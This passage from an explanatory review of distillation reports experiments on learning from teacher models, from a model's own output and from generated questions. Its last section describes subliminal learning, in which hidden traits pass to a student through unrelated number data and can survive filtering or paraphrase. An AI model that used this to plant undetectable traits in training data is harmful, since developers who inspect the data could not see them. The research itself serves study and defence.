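| Student, best of five chosen by the teacher | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
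| Student, shown the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Teacher | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student and teacher in turn (TESSY) | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The teacher's responses made the student worse on every test and more than halved its score on OJBench. Only the mixed responses improved the student. Its own responses, when the teacher just chose among them, did little harm but didn't help.

Response length may account for part of the gap. When the team capped responses at 40,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b itself scored 11 points lower on OJBench than the two models writing together. With a 64,000-token cap, it scored slightly higher than they did. A student that copies its long reasoning may therefore reach the 40,000-token limit the team used for testing before it finishes its answer.

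The damage was also smaller when the teacher was closer to the student. TESSY's lead over ordinary distillation was 1.1 points with a larger Qwen3 model as teacher, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 with gpt-oss-120b. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that data from a model's own lineage appeared to help more, but that the data's average likelihood under the student did not predict which sources helped. It suggests that sources differ in the direction they push the parameters as well as how strongly, though it did not measure this directly.

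GAD's advantage over ordinary distillation fits the same account, since a GAD student trains on responses in its own words.

### A model with the answers against larger teachers

A student can also get its feedback from a copy of itself. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with distillation from teachers about 4.5 times the student's size. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers a question. A slowly updated copy then processes that answer with the correct solution in its prompt and supplies target probabilities for each token. The student's prompt does not include the solution, which makes this a form of context distillation, as in Dromedary.

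The full method, UniSD*, also gives less weight to tokens whose probabilities vary with the worked examples the copy sees. In the table, ScienceQA (school science) and MBPP (programming) match the training data, while GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming) are related tests it does not cover. All scores are percentages.

| Source of the target probabilities | ScienceQA | MBPP | GPQA | HumanEval |
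|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.5 | 70.8 | 31.0 | 80.5 |
| The model itself, with the solutions | 85.0 | 74.7 | 36.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.1 | 72.4 | 31.2 | 81.7 |

The model scored higher on all four tests with itself as teacher than with the stronger Qwen2.5 32B. The margin of error for the GPQA score is more than 4 points, so that gain is only suggestive. UniSD* doesn't need a stronger model, but someone still has to write a correct solution for every training question. A few mistakes in these solutions do little harm. When Jin and colleagues made 5 to 20 per cent of the ScienceQA solutions wrong, accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the result with clean data, while ordinary SFT on corrupted answers lost 5.2 points.

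After training on text written by Qwen3-32B, a different large teacher, the student scored 88.5 per cent on ScienceQA, 3.5 points above UniSD*. It scored below UniSD* on the other three tests.

### Where a strong teacher wins

The best evidence for using data from a stronger teacher comes from students that lacked the knowledge or skill being taught, which their own data could not supply.

In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 to 939,000 examples from Tülu 3's dataset. For comparison, they first trained a 70B Llama model on the same examples, then used its probabilities for every token to train the smaller models.

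When trained on 10,000 examples, the 8B student averaged 44.7 on five tests with the teacher and 42.6 without it. When trained on all 939,000, it averaged 51.5 with the teacher and 51.6 without it. Liu and colleagues infer that a student with enough data can learn directly from that data most of what such a teacher knows. This is hard to reconcile with the teacher's own average of 66.4, which is about 15 points higher than the student's with either form of training.

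The result changed when they used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the teacher. This model is about the same size, but Meta had tuned it on much more varied data. It added about 4 points even with the full dataset, presumably because it could teach the student things missing from the 939,000 examples.

Teacher models helped most where human data was scarce. For the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the team had 1,100 human-written training examples. The 70B teacher generated another 100,000 questions with answers. The students trained first on the generated questions and answers, then on the human examples with the teacher's probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

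| Student | Human examples, no teacher | Human examples, teacher's probabilities | With 100,000 teacher-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.7 | 38.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3 | 68.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0 | 77.1 | 85.7 |

The smallest student started barely above chance and gained more than 40 points, while the 8B student, which started with a higher score, gained less than 8. The last column combines a strong teacher with almost a hundred times as much data, so the experiment doesn't show how 100,000 questions from a weaker teacher would have compared.

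TESSY's experiments also suggest that whether a teacher helps depends on the student's starting point as well as on the teacher. Training on text from gpt-oss-120b harmed Qwen3-8B, which could already reason, but improved the base version of that model, which had not yet been trained to reason. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B also improved slightly. The 2023 imitation study likewise found that a proprietary teacher's answers improved the particular skill they covered.

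A teacher can also be too weak. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking could be a poor teacher for the larger Qwen3-14B, while DeepSeek-R1 often failed to help the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. QwQ-32B was often a better teacher than models with 235 and 671 billion parameters. The study found no simple rule for pairing teachers with students by size or family.

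### How much the questions matter

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation*, while the comparisons above changed who writes or scores the responses. Their student model writes its own responses and an open-weight teacher supplies target probabilities for each token, so training needs no reference responses.

The experiments used two student-teacher pairs. In one, the student was a 1.5B reasoning model and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning. In the other, the student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests at the best checkpoint of each run.

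| Training questions | 1.5B student, teacher of the same size | 1.7B student, 30B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 real questions | 56.4 | 47.4 |
| 8 real questions | 56.3 | 47.7 |
| 64 questions written by the teacher | 56.6 | 49.2 |

Training on eight questions improved the student as much as training on 17,000. The student generates a different response each time it is given a question, and the teacher gives feedback on every token, so even a few questions produce a lot of feedback. The subject of the questions also made little difference. When the students were trained on programming problems, their gains in mathematics were 96 and 92 per cent as large as with mathematics questions.

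Li and colleagues also combined three teachers, one each for mathematics, programming and following instructions. A 3B student averaged 31.3 with 1,000 questions the teachers wrote and 31.2 with 7,458 real questions.

The method is called data-free and its questions self-generated, but the teacher, not the student, writes them. In an experiment with empty prompts, the 1.5B student made up a question and answered it in 62 per cent of its responses and kept almost all of the usual gain, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 0.1 per cent and kept 7 per cent of the gain. The results show that a developer can do without a large collection of requests, but these experiments still needed a teacher whose token probabilities the developer could read.

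### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The comparisons above measure what developers want a student to learn, but a student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

A model receives a prompt saying that it loves a certain animal, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything but numbers. A second copy of the model, without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on lists from a copy prompted to love wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent when training and testing both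 used Qwen's standard introductory prompt, and in up to 97.9 per cent when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

One proposed explanation is that a model's parameters link unrelated tokens. Making "wolf" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely, and training on those numbers makes "wolf" more likely in return. These links depend on the model, which would explain why the teacher and student usually need a common origin. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect does not appear when they come from different reference models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, and found no transfer in either direction. A Qwen student named cats in 2.0 per cent of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model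 with a preference for cats, and in 1.2 per cent afterwards.

However, the teacher and student may not always need a common origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours can pass between different Pythia and OLMo models, including when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

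$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits the size of the matrices $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Traits passed best at intermediate ranks, and the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also weakened when the prompt changed: at the rank that gave 50.4 per cent, removing Qwen's standard prompt only during testing cut the figure to 12.9 per cent. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there.

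Training data can usually pass a generator's hidden habits to a student only if the two models share a base, which is always true of self-generated data. If the two are identical, there is no difference to pass on, but most of the methods in the table create one. Dromedary's answers came from LLaMA with a long prompt that the training data left out, which is close to the design of the number experiment. Magpie-Air trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on text from its tuned version. In either case, the student could pick up an unwanted habit from examples that look harmless.

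Reading the examples would not reliably reveal hidden traits that the student model could inherit from them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such traits can survive a faithful paraphrase of the data, and concludes that filtering by meaning may not control what the student inherits. A developer can instead test the student on subjects absent from the data and compare its behaviour before and after training. Text from a model unrelated to the student is probably less likely to pass on hidden traits, although the student can still learn bad habits from its visible content.

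Methods that repeatedly retrain a model on its own output could in principle pass a trait from one round to the next. Most experiments on subliminal learning have covered a single round, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists whether such traits persist over several rounds as a question for future research.
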